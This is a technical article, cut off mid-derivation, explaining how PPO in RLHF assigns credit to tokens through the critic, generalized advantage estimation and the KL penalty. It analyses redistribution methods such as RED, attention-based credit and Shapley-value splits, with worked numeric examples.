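# Redistributed token rewards in PPO for language models: the critic, generalized advantage estimation and the per-token KL penalty

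## How PPO turns one response score into token updates

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on judgements about its answers. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers use the comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, to give higher scores to the kind of answer people prefer. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The classic choice is proximal policy optimization (PPO). *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games.

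The reward model gives one score to a whole answer, but PPO raises or lowers the probability of each token (a word or a piece of a word) separately, so it needs some measure of how good each token was. The standard arrangement assigns the whole score to the last token. PPO then has to estimate how much the earlier tokens contributed, which researchers call the credit assignment problem. Since 2024, several groups have tried dividing the score among the tokens before PPO starts its calculation. Depending on a few formulas inside PPO, such a split can speed up learning, do nothing, or change what the model learns.

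### Text as a sequence of decisions

A language model writes one token at a time, and reinforcement learning treats each token as a decision. The state $s_t$ is the prompt $x$ plus the previous tokens $y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}$. The action is the next token $y_t$. The policy $\pi$ is the language model, which gives a probability distribution over the next token in each state. The transition is deterministic, since the next state $s_{t+1}$ is just $s_t$ with $y_t$ appended. The episode ends at token $T$, when the model writes its end-of-sequence token or reaches a length limit.

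This description fits the theory exactly because appending a token does not involve the model's parameters, as Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) explain in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*. The gradient of a whole response's log-probability is therefore the sum of the gradients of its token log-probabilities, and an ordinary pass through the network computes those.

PPO uses three networks besides the policy. The reference model is a frozen copy of the language model from before reinforcement learning. The reward model, also frozen, scores a finished response, producing the response score $R$. The critic $V$, which trains alongside the policy, takes the prompt and an unfinished response and predicts the sum of the rewards still to come. In NVIDIA's NeMo RL training library, the critic has the same architecture as the policy, with an added output that gives one number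 per token, according to the company's 2026 guide *An In-Depth Walkthrough of PPO in NeMo RL*.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which is popular for training on mathematical reasoning, has no critic. It compares several responses to the same prompt and gives every token in a response the same weight, whereas PPO gives each token its own weight.

### The standard reward vector

Training against a reward model alone tends to pull the policy far from the text it started with, so RLHF charges the policy for moving away from the reference model. The charge at token $t$ depends on the log-ratio

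$$k_t = \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)},$$

which is positive when the policy gives the sampled token more probability than the reference model does. The KL coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the charge. In the standard arrangement, often called sparse reward, the rewards are

$$r_t = -\beta k_t \quad (t < T), \qquad r_T = R - \beta k_T.$$

Every token pays the per-token KL penalty, and the last token also collects the response score. Added up over the response, the rewards come to $R$ minus $\beta$ times the log-ratio of the whole response. The average of that log-ratio over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference model, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. So PPO is maximizing the expected score minus $\beta$ times that divergence. (Some implementations put the KL term in the loss instead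 of the reward.)

Strictly speaking, only the score is sparse. The KL penalty already gives almost every token a nonzero reward, but Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024) point out in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it carries no information about how to raise the score.

The return-to-go of token $t$ is the sum of the rewards from that token to the end:

$$G_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} r_k.$$

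A policy gradient method multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability by some weight, and $G_t$ is a valid weight. The rewards before token $t$ can drop out because of a short identity. For any state $s$,

$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, \nabla \log \pi(a \mid s) = \sum_a \nabla \pi(a \mid s) = \nabla 1 = 0.$$

The log-probability gradient averages to zero over the tokens the policy might have drawn, and the average stays zero when the gradient is multiplied by any quantity that does not depend on the draw. In the standard arrangement, such quantities include the rewards given before token $t$ and the critic's prediction $V(s_t)$, which depends only on the text before the token. Subtracting either one changes how noisy the gradient estimate is but not its expected value. This holds only if the subtracted quantity does not depend on token $t$ or on anything written after it.

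Subtracting $V(s_t)$ turns the weight into an advantage, an estimate of how much better the result of choosing the token was than the critic's prediction for that state. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.

### From rewards to advantages

PPO usually computes its advantages by generalized advantage estimation (GAE), from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. The building block is the temporal-difference error

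$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $V(s_{T+1}) = 0$, because no reward follows the end of the response. It compares the critic's forecast before the token with the reward the token earned plus the forecast after it. GAE adds up these errors from token $t$ onwards, with weights that shrink geometrically:

$$A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

In code this is a single backward pass over the response, $A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda A_{t+1}$, starting from zero after the last token.

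Gamma discounts later rewards and is normally 1 for language models. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026 edition) reports this setting in virtually all RLHF implementations. The reward model judges the whole response, so a discount would give early tokens less credit only because they come early. A discount is also mathematically unnecessary, since every response ends. However, Shen and colleagues note that several implementations keep gamma slightly below 1 inside GAE to reduce noise on long responses. Lambda sets how much the estimate relies on sampled rewards versus the critic. A common default is 0.95, which NVIDIA's example configuration also uses.

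With both parameters at 1 the formula collapses. Every forecast after the first enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so

$$A_t = \sum_{k=t}^{T} \bigl[r_k + V(s_{k+1}) - V(s_k)\bigr] = \sum_{k=t}^{T} r_k + V(s_{T+1}) - V(s_t) = G_t - V(s_t).$$

When $\lambda = 1$, the advantage is the return-to-go minus the critic's prediction, $V(s_t)$. By the identity above, subtracting $V(s_t)$ doesn't bias the gradient, though a bad critic makes it noisier. When $\lambda < 1$, the advantage also depends on some of the critic's later predictions, whose errors can bias the gradient.

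The critic learns from the same calculation. Its regression target at token $t$ is $A_t + V_{\text{old}}(s_t)$, where $V_{\text{old}}$ is the critic's prediction when the policy generated the response, and its loss is the squared distance to that target. When gamma and lambda are both 1, the target is $G_t$, so the critic learns to predict the score minus the KL penalties rather than the score alone.

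A made-up response of three tokens shows the parts together. Let $R = 0.8$, $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 1$.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio $k_t$ | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| Reward $r_t$ | −0.05 | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| Critic's prediction $V(s_t)$ | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Temporal-difference error $\delta_t$ | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Return-to-go $G_t$ | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Advantage, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
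| Advantage, $\lambda = 0.95$ | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Critic target, $\lambda = 0.95$ | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Token 2 receives a small bonus because the policy gave it less probability than the reference model did. Although the whole score arrives at token 3, token 1 has the largest advantage, because the critic predicted 0.40 at the start and the response earned 0.74. Early tokens can therefore receive a learning signal even when the reward is sparse. When lambda is 1, the full score enters every token's advantage, and the advantages differ mostly in how much of the score the critic had already predicted. Redistributing the reward adds to a method that already assigns credit token by token, so its benefit depends on how well the critic already assigns that credit.

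### The clipped update

Generating responses is expensive, and PPO is built to take several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step the policy no longer matches the one that wrote the responses. PPO corrects for this with the probability ratio

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy at the time of sampling, and it maximizes the average over tokens of

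$$\min\bigl(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\bigr).$$

The clip function clips the ratio to the range $[1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon]$. The gradient is zero for a token with a positive advantage once its ratio rises above $1+\epsilon$, and for a token with a negative advantage once its ratio falls below $1-\epsilon$. In every other case the ordinary gradient applies, including when the policy has moved in the wrong direction. Schulman and colleagues originally tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. The average score was 0.82 with $\epsilon = 0.2$ and −0.39 with no clipping or penalty.

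At the first gradient step on each batch, the ratio is exactly 1 and clipping has no effect, so the update for each token is $A_t$ times the gradient of its log-probability. Lambert notes that developers often take only one step per batch, in which case this is the entire update. He gives the Tülu 3 models as a mixed case, with four update passes per batch at 8 and 70 billion parameters and one at 405 billion. Redistributing the reward therefore affects PPO mostly through $A_t$.

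The denominator of the ratio uses the old policy, the policy that sampled the batch. It is easy to confuse with the reference model in the KL penalty, but PPO replaces the old policy after every batch, while the reference model usually stays the same for the whole run. The algorithm listing in *RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) puts the reference policy in the ratio, where standard PPO uses the old policy.

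### What a redistribution replaces

A redistribution method changes one term of the reward vector. In place of $R$ at the last token it pays a token reward $c_t$ at each token, and the KL penalty stays as it was:

$$r_t = c_t - \beta k_t.$$

Splitting the score across tokens can change their returns-to-go even when the total reward for the response stays the same. If the score of 0.8 in the example above is split into 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the rewards become 0.45, 0.22 and 0.07, which still total 0.74. The returns-to-go become 0.74, 0.29 and 0.07. Token 1's is unchanged, but those of tokens 2 and 3 are smaller because part of the score now arrives before them, so the critic's targets change too.

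Redistribution methods fall into two families, according to how much of the response they use to set a token's reward. Prefix-difference redistribution runs the reward model on the unfinished text. The model's output on the prompt and the tokens so far is the prefix score $\Phi$, and each token's reward is the change in that score when the token is added, $c_t = \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$. This form is known in reinforcement learning as potential-based shaping, and RED uses it. Li and colleagues illustrate it with a prompt asking whether Walt Disney was the original creator of Mickey Mouse and a response that begins with "Yes" and scores 0.8. Sparse reward gives 0 for "Yes" and 0.8 at the end-of-sequence token. If the prefix score were 0.1 on the bare prompt and 0.6 after "Yes" (invented figures), "Yes" would receive a reward of 0.5. The token rewards would add up to 0.7 because the prompt's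 own score of 0.1 is subtracted, and that score is the same for every response to the prompt.

Finished-response redistribution divides the score after the response is complete. The simplest version would give every token an equal share. Chan and colleagues use the attention weights from the reward model's last layer, which measure how strongly each token feeds into the final output. They average the weights over the layer's attention heads and rescale them to sum to 1 over the response. A token with 30 percent of the attention in a response that scores 0.8 would receive 0.24. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, use Shapley values, a rule from cooperative game theory. They measure how the score changes when a piece of text is added to different subsets of the other pieces, average the changes, and assign the result to the last token of the piece.

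In practice, the families differ in when a token's reward is fixed. A prefix difference is fixed as soon as the policy has written the token. An attention share or a Shapley value also depends on later tokens, so the same opening word can receive 0.24 in one response and 0.05 in another.

With either family, one round of training runs as follows.

1. The policy writes a batch of responses, and the training program stores each token's probability for use as $\pi_{\text{old}}$.
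2. The reward model scores each finished response, giving $R$.
3. The redistribution method converts the score into token rewards $c_1, \dots, c_T$. (Standard PPO skips this step, which amounts to $c_T = R$ and zero elsewhere.)
4. The program compares the policy with the reference model and subtracts $\beta k_t$ from each token reward.
5. The critic predicts $V$ for every state, and GAE runs backwards from the last token to produce the advantages and the critic's targets.
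6. The optimizer updates the policy on the clipped objective and the critic on the squared error, for one or more passes over the batch.

Li and colleagues follow this order in RED. NVIDIA's loop, which has no redistribution step, updates the critic before the policy within each pass and makes four passes in the example configuration. The rewards and advantages do not change during those passes. Shen and colleagues describe the usual practice as computing the whole reward sequence once, when the policy generates the responses, and keeping it until the next batch. Redistribution therefore affects the policy only through the advantages from step 5, and the critic only through the critic's training targets.

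## Token rewards from prefix scores act as a fixed addition to the critic

RED uses prefix-difference redistribution, which rewards each token with the change in prefix score. In PPO, this produces exactly the same advantages as leaving the whole score at the last token and adding the prefix score to the critic's predictions. Any gain from RED must therefore come from prefix scores making those predictions more useful.

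### How RED computes a token reward

The usual reward model is a language model with a scoring head, an extra layer that turns the network's internal state at the last token into one number. Li and colleagues also apply this head to the internal states at all earlier tokens. One pass over the finished response then gives every prefix score without any retraining, and subtracting each score from the next gives the token rewards $c_t = \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$. This requires a left-to-right reward model, whose internal state at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it. If the state also depended on later tokens, as in a bidirectional network, $\Phi$ would no longer be a function of the unfinished text alone.

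The reward $c_t$ is an ordinary Markovian reward, meaning that it depends only on the current state and action. Li and colleagues call these rewards non-Markovian because the formula uses an earlier score as well as the current one. However, the state $s_t$ is the whole text so far, and appending the token $y_t$ gives $s_{t+1}$, so the state and token determine both scores. Attention shares and Shapley values depend on more than the current state and token.

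### What the token rewards add up to

When we add up the token rewards, every prefix score except the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t = \Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_1) = R - \Phi(s_1).$$

The prefix score of the finished response is $R$, and $s_1$ is the prompt alone. The policy therefore receives $R$ minus the reward model's score for the prompt.

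That subtraction does not change which policy is best. For a prompt $x$, PPO is now maximizing

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[R(x,y)] - \Phi(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

and the middle term is the same for every policy, because the prompt comes from a dataset. Li and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the known solution of this problem, in which the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(R(x,y)/\beta)$. Subtracting $\Phi(x)$ from the score multiplies all these weights by the same factor, which disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1.

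They also argue that the prompt term is useful in itself because it encourages exploration on prompts with positive scores and caution on prompts with negative ones. This seems doubtful for PPO. The prompt's score enters only $c_1$, and later tokens' advantages do not include $c_1$, so the term directly affects only the first token. It shifts the advantage of every possible first token by the same amount, so its average effect on the gradient is zero. In an ablation, Li and colleagues added the prompt's score back in equal parts across all tokens, and this did worse than full RED on test prompts. But the size of each part depends on the length of the finished response, so the ablation changed more than the prompt term.

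Prefix differences also cancel any constant offset in the reward model's scores, which the critic would have to learn with the sparse reward. The offset is arbitrary in a reward model trained on comparisons, because the training loss depends only on the difference between two responses' scores. Adding 5 to every output would fit the comparisons equally well.

### Why the advantages match those of a different critic

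Take any critic $V$, with $V(s_{T+1}) = 0$ as before, and define a second critic $W$ by

$$W(s_t) = V(s_t) + \Phi(s_t) \quad (t \le T), \qquad W(s_{T+1}) = 0.$$

Set gamma to 1. For any token before the last, the temporal-difference error with RED's rewards and critic $V$ is

$$\delta_t = \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) - \beta k_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t) = -\beta k_t + W(s_{t+1}) - W(s_t).$$

The right-hand side is the error for the sparse reward with critic $W$, since the sparse reward before the last token consists of the KL penalty alone. At the last token,

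$$\delta_T = R - \Phi(s_T) - \beta k_T - V(s_T) = R - \beta k_T - W(s_T),$$

which is again the sparse-reward error with critic $W$. GAE builds its advantages from these errors and nothing else. The two set-ups therefore give the same advantage to every token of every sampled response, whatever the value of lambda.

The token rewards and the critic must use different values for the finished response. In the token rewards, $\Phi(s_{T+1})$ equals $R$, which is how the response score reaches the policy. In the critic $W$, the value after the last token must be zero because no reward follows it. A program that leaves $R$ at the last token and also adds all the prefix differences counts the response score twice. In their appendix, Li and colleagues write the redistributed reward as the original reward plus a change in potential. This agrees with their main formula only if the potential drops to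 zero once the response is complete, so that the last token receives $R + 0 - \Phi(s_T)$.

The same rule applies to reward shaping in any task that ends: the potential must be zero at the end. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that each step subtracts the potential the previous step added, but no step follows the last one to subtract its potential. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, state the identity for actor-critic methods in general. Besides zero potential at the end, they require unnormalized rewards and correct handling of time limits.

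The identity follows more quickly from reward shaping. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that adding $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ to each reward does not change the optimal policy, for any function $\Phi$ of the state. Schulman and colleagues then pointed out that GAE already shapes rewards this way, with the critic $V$ as $\Phi$. The shaped reward is then the temporal-difference error, $r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$, and the advantage is the sum of these shaped rewards discounted by $\gamma\lambda$. RED shapes the reward with $\Phi$ and GAE shapes the result with $V$, which is equivalent to shaping once with $V + \Phi$.

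RED's formula omits the gamma that appears in the formula of Ng and colleagues. With gamma below 1, each token before the last therefore receives an extra reward of $(1-\gamma)\Phi(s_{t+1})$ compared with the sparse reward and critic $W$. At $\gamma = 0.99$ and a prefix score of 2, this adds 0.02 for each further token of well-scored text. Li and colleagues set gamma to 1, which removes the extra reward, but some PPO implementations set it slightly lower, which makes the identity only approximate.

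### A four-token example

Suppose a four-token response scores $R = 2$, and the prefix scores are 0 for the prompt alone and 1.5, 1, 1.8 and 2 after each successive token. Suppose also that there is no KL penalty, gamma and lambda are 1, and the critic predicts zero everywhere, roughly as an untrained one might.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix score before the token | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.8 |
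| Prefix score after the token | 1.5 | 1 | 1.8 | 2 |
| Token reward $c_t$ | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Advantage: token rewards, zero critic | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Advantage: sparse reward, zero critic | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Advantage: sparse reward, critic equal to $\Phi$ | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |

With the sparse reward and a zero critic, PPO reinforces all four tokens equally. With token rewards, it mostly reinforces the first. Using the prefix score as the critic gives the same numbers without redistributing the reward (last row).

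Token 2 lowered the score by 0.5, yet its advantage is positive because the score later rose from 1 to 2. With lambda at 1, the advantage includes all later rewards. Based on this sample, PPO will make token 2 more likely, but by less than it would with the sparse reward.

### A fixed addition compared with a better starting point

*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proved a version of this identity long before RLHF. The proof is for Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated future reward for each action in each state. It compares a learner that receives shaping rewards based on $\Phi$ with one that receives none but whose table starts out higher by $\Phi(s)$ in every state $s$. If both go through the same experiences, every update changes the two tables by the same amount, so they always differ by exactly $\Phi(s)$. This difference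 is the same for all actions in a state, so any rule that chooses actions by comparing their values behaves identically with either table. Wiewiora notes that the result extends to other temporal-difference methods, including those with eligibility traces, which spread each error back over earlier steps much as lambda does in GAE.

The same induction works for PPO if we treat $\Phi$ as a permanent part of the critic. One run uses RED's rewards and a critic network $V$. Another uses the sparse reward and a critic that outputs $V + \Phi$, in which only $V$ trains. Both start from the same weights and use the same random draws. The first batch gives both runs the same advantages. In the second run, the critic's target and prediction at token $t$ are both higher by $\Phi(s_t)$, so the error and the gradient are the same too. The two runs therefore have the same weights after this update and every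 later one. *PROMPTMINER* (2025), a paper on recovering the prompts behind AI-generated images, proves the equivalence for a single PPO update, covering the advantages, the clipped objective and the critic's loss.

In a table, starting the values at $\Phi$ has the same effect as permanently adding $\Phi$ to them, because each entry changes independently. Training a neural network on one state also changes its predictions for others, so a critic that starts out equal to $\Phi$ can lose that information, while a frozen $\Phi$ added to its output does not change. Wiewiora suspected that shaping might still have an advantage in this case, because $\Phi$ can be any function of the state, including one that the learner could not represent. In RLHF, $\Phi$ is the output of a complete reward model, which may well predict some things that the critic has not yet learned.

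Part of the Q-learning explanation does not apply to PPO. A Q-learner chooses actions from its table of values, so a high starting value makes it try actions it has not tried yet. In PPO, the policy chooses the tokens, and the critic affects the policy only through the advantages.

In PPO, too, the potential adds to the learner's own starting values. Müller and Kudenko showed this effect with Q-learning on a 25 by 25 grid, using the exact optimal values as the potential, which is the best guidance a potential can give. Learners whose tables started at 1 or −1 still failed to converge within 100,000 steps, while those that started at 0 or 0.01 converged. PPO could have a similar problem if the critic's first predictions are far from zero. For instance, a critic initialized from the reward model would begin near $\Phi$, and RED would then add $\Phi$ again.

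For the argument to hold over a whole run, $\Phi$ must also stay fixed, as it does with a frozen reward model. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stresses that the classical guarantee covers only potentials that don't change over time. According to Müller and Kudenko, earlier work found that a changing potential can still preserve the optimal policy but is no longer equivalent to a change of starting values. If developers updated the reward model halfway through a PPO run, $V + \Phi$ would jump by the change in $\Phi$, and the critic would have to adjust.

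### The expected gradient at lambda = 1

When gamma and lambda are both 1, RED's advantage for token $t$ is

$$A_t = G_t^{\text{sparse}} - V(s_t) - \Phi(s_t),$$

where $G_t^{\text{sparse}}$ is the return-to-go under the sparse reward. Both subtracted terms depend only on the text before token $t$, so neither has any effect on the expected gradient. RED and the sparse reward therefore push the policy in the same direction on average, however poor the prefix scores are. (This holds exactly for the first gradient step on each batch. On later steps, different advantages can lead PPO to clip different tokens.)

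He, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, prove a more general result. Suppose that every token has some true reward, perhaps unknown, and that the response score is the sum of these rewards. Suppose also that each token's reward depends only on that token and the text before it. Then the response score alone is enough for an unbiased estimate of the policy gradient that the true token rewards would give. With gamma at 1,

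$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} R\, \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

Their own formula replaces $R$ with the average score of all responses that share the first $t$ tokens. The score of a single sampled response is an unbiased estimate of that average.

The correct weight for token $t$ is the expected reward from that token onwards. Adding the rewards of the earlier tokens, $c_1 + \dots + c_{t-1}$, to this weight does not change the expected gradient, by the identity about baselines, because the text before token $t$ already determines them. The earlier and later rewards sum to the whole response score, so weighting each token by that score gives the same expected gradient.

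RED meets the assumption because its earlier rewards add up to $\Phi(s_t) - \Phi(s_1)$, which the policy can no longer influence when it chooses token $t$. The proof would fail for a method in which the reward of token 1 depends on what the policy writes at token 7, because the earlier rewards would then vary with the choice at token 2 and could not be added or dropped without changing the result.

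He and colleagues conclude that PPO, GRPO and similar algorithms can already learn from token-level rewards when they receive only a response score, and that developers would do better to improve the reward model. This is right for the expected gradient, but the paper's title implies a broader result. For methods with a critic, the argument uses exact value functions, whereas PPO has a learned critic and usually a lambda below 1. He and colleagues acknowledge that an inaccurate critic biases the estimate early in training when lambda is small.

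The theorem also does not cover the speed of learning. Two estimates with the same average can need very different numbers of responses before the noise averages out. He and colleagues write that giving known token-level rewards at the tokens concerned, instead of combining them into one score, may help early in training. They also list precise token rewards among the ways to improve an RLHF system, since practice can fall short of the theory.

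### When the variance falls

Whether RED reduces the noise depends on how good a baseline $V + \Phi$ is. For one token in a given state, we can work this out exactly. Let $g = \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid s_t)$, let $G$ be the sparse return-to-go, and let $b$ be the baseline. The total variance of the gradient estimate $g\,(G - b)$, summed over the network's parameters, is

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\|g\|^2 (G-b)^2\bigr] - \bigl\|\mathbb{E}[g\,G]\bigr\|^2.$$

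Only the first term contains $b$, and it is quadratic, with its minimum at

$$b^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\|g\|^2 G]}{\mathbb{E}[\|g\|^2]}.$$

Any other baseline adds $\mathbb{E}[\|g\|^2]\,(b - b^*)^2$ to the variance. RED therefore lowers the variance for this token if $V + \Phi$ is closer to $b^*$ than the predictions of a critic trained on the sparse reward would have been, and raises it if $V + \Phi$ is further away. (The gradient of a whole response also contains cross-terms between tokens, so this is not quite the full account.)

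If the critic predicts zero and $b^*$ is positive, RED helps when $\Phi$ lies between 0 and $2b^*$. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (2023) gives the matching result for single-step tasks, where a positive potential increases the variance if it exceeds twice the reward of every action. The paper's example is a potential taken from an optimal policy while the current policy is still bad. A reward model could cause the same problem if it gives high scores to promising openings that the policy usually continues badly.

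The best baseline $b^*$ is an average of returns that gives more weight to tokens with larger gradients, so it can differ greatly from the expected return that a critic learns. *ABC* (2026), a paper on variance reduction, gives an example with two actions, worth 0 and 1. If the policy picks the better action with probability $p$, the expected return is exactly $p$. Using it as the baseline gives a higher variance than using no baseline whenever $p$ is above 2/3, and 64 times the variance at $p = 0.9$. This happens because the formula above gives $b^* = 1 - p$, which is 0.1 here, so a baseline of 0 is much closer to it than a baseline of 0.9. He et al. recommend the expected return as a near-optimal baseline, but they assume that the return is unrelated to the gradient, which is false in this example. A language model is often nearly certain of its next token, so this case is not unusual.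 A more accurate prediction of the final score usually, but not always, makes a better baseline.

Suppose that in the four-token response, the policy's average final scores from the four states are 1, 1.6, 1.2 and 1.9, and that these are also the best baselines. A zero critic is off by those full amounts. Adding the prefix scores 0, 1.5, 1 and 1.8 reduces the errors to 1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. But if a critic has already learned the four averages from the sparse reward when the developers switch RED on, its predictions plus $\Phi$ are too high by 1.5, 1 and 1.8 at the last three tokens. The updates then get noisier until the critic has learned to predict the averages minus $\Phi$.

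Two papers measured how well prefix scores from real reward models predict the final score. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) used 50 prompts from a dataset of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, with responses from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The correlation between partial and final scores rose from 0.51 after the first block of tokens to 0.97 after the third. *InCo-DPO* (2025) used another reward model and five responses per prompt, and found a correlation of 0.81 between the score of the first 100 tokens and the final score. This figure is inflated because some responses were shorter than 100 tokens, which made their partial and final scores identical.

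These numbers suggest that $\Phi$ contains a good deal of information about the final score, at least after the opening. The prefix score predicts worst at early tokens, where the sparse reward leaves the most uncertainty. Correlation also ignores the level of the scores. If a reward model rates every unfinished response 3 points too low, its scores can correlate perfectly with the final ones and still make a bad baseline until the critic learns the offset. Correlations across many prompts may also partly reflect differences in prompt difficulty, which the critic can learn from the prompt alone.

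One remedy is to train the reward model to score unfinished text by its expected final score, as *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes. If a user asks for the capital of Italy, such a model's score falls while the response reads "It is" and rises sharply at "Rome". If $\Phi$ were exactly the expected final score under the current policy, and there were no KL penalty, the critic would have nothing left to learn. Schulman and colleagues make the same point about shaping in general, observing that every state in the shaped task has value zero when the potential equals the true value function. In RLHF, $\Phi$ could match the expected final score only temporarily, because the policy changes during training while the reward model stays fixed.

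Small grid worlds provide the most direct test of how much the choice of potential matters for PPO. Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained agents to reach a goal past a line of lava while seeing only the squares around them. A potential based on walking distance around the lava made PPO learn faster than no shaping. A potential based on straight-line distance made no detectable difference to learning speed and more than doubled the number of deaths in lava early in training. Both potentials left the optimal policy essentially unchanged. Even with the walking-distance potential, some runs on a second map, where the agents had a narrower view, got stuck in loops and never learned. These agents used a lambda of 0.95, so the runs differed in more than variance.

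### RED's claim that the advantage stays the same

As training goes on, the critic adapts to RED's rewards. Its targets are lower by $\Phi(s_t)$ than with the sparse reward, so a critic that fits them perfectly predicts the policy's true value function minus $\Phi$. Adding $\Phi$ back gives the true value function, which a perfect critic would also learn from the sparse reward. Both rewards then give every token the same advantage, for any lambda. The advantages can differ only while the critic is imperfect, either because it is still adapting or because one of the two functions is harder for it to represent.

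Li and colleagues give a proof that the advantage under RED's rewards equals the original advantage. They conclude that the direction of the policy gradient is unchanged, and that this allows faster convergence. Their proof uses the exact value function for each reward, so it applies to true advantages and to the estimates of a perfectly adapted critic, but not to the estimates PPO makes while the critic is still learning. In the four-token example, the same zero critic gives advantage estimates of 2, 0.5, 1 and 0.2 with token rewards, and 2 for every token without them.

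The claim is also hard to reconcile with RED's promised speedup, because PPO would make the same updates if the estimated advantages were always the same. *PROMPTMINER* correctly distinguishes two cases. Shifting the critic by $-\Phi$ along with the rewards reproduces ordinary PPO exactly, while changing only the rewards gives different advantages early in training. RED does the latter, so its head start lasts only until an ordinary critic would have learned as much.

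## Splitting the score after the response is finished: equal totals, different gradients

RED leaves the expected gradient unchanged at lambda = 1 because later tokens cannot change a prefix difference. Attention shares, equal shares and Shapley values can depend on later tokens. They still add up to the response score, so the best policy under the sparse reward stays the best. However, with these methods the choice of a token can change the rewards of earlier tokens, and PPO leaves out this effect because it credits a token only with the rewards from that token onwards. Its expected gradient therefore differs from the sparse reward's and can favour the worse of two responses.

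### The formulas

In each formula below, the method redistributes the whole score. The KL penalty doesn't affect the argument, because each token's log-ratio depends only on that token and the text before it.

Equal shares are the simplest case:

$$c_t = \frac{R}{T}.$$

Chan and colleagues use this split as a baseline. Their own method, Attention Based Credit (ABC, unrelated to the variance-reduction paper of the same name), pays

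$$c_t = \alpha_t R,$$

where $\alpha_t$ is token $t$'s share of the reward model's attention in the finished response. The paper's first formula adds these rewards to the original $R$ at the last token, which pays the score twice. Its second formula has a mixing weight and keeps the total at $R$.

Cao and colleagues divide the response into $N$ units, which can be tokens, phrases or sentences. Let $v(S)$ be the score of the response when blanks replace every unit outside the set $S$, with $v(\emptyset) = 0$. SCAR pays unit $i$ its Shapley value,

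$$\mathrm{SV}_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr],$$

at the unit's last token. The values of all the units add up to $R$.

The fourth method comes from Koo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization*. They take an attribution $\phi_t$ for each token from SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, or from LIME, which fits a small linear model to the reward model's scores for masked copies of the text. A softmax turns the attributions into shares:

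$$c_t = R\,\frac{e^{\phi_t}}{\sum_{k=1}^{T} e^{\phi_k}}.$$

The softmax makes every share positive, even for a token that lowered the score. Attention shares are never negative either. Chan and colleagues list this as a limitation, because good and bad parts of a response receive equal rewards if they attract equal attention. SCAR, however, can give a unit a negative reward.

With equal shares, later tokens change $c_t$ only through the response score and the length. With the other methods, $c_t$ also depends on how the reward model processes the early tokens given the later ones.

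### Which earlier rewards PPO can ignore

Write $g_t = \nabla \log \pi(y_t \mid s_t)$ for the log-probability gradient of token $t$, and $P_t = c_1 + \dots + c_{t-1}$ for the rewards paid before it. Since the token rewards add up to $R$, the return-to-go is $G_t = R - P_t$. The gradient of the expected score splits into two parts:

$$\nabla \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t R\, g_t\Bigr] = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t G_t\, g_t\Bigr] + \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t P_t\, g_t\Bigr].$$

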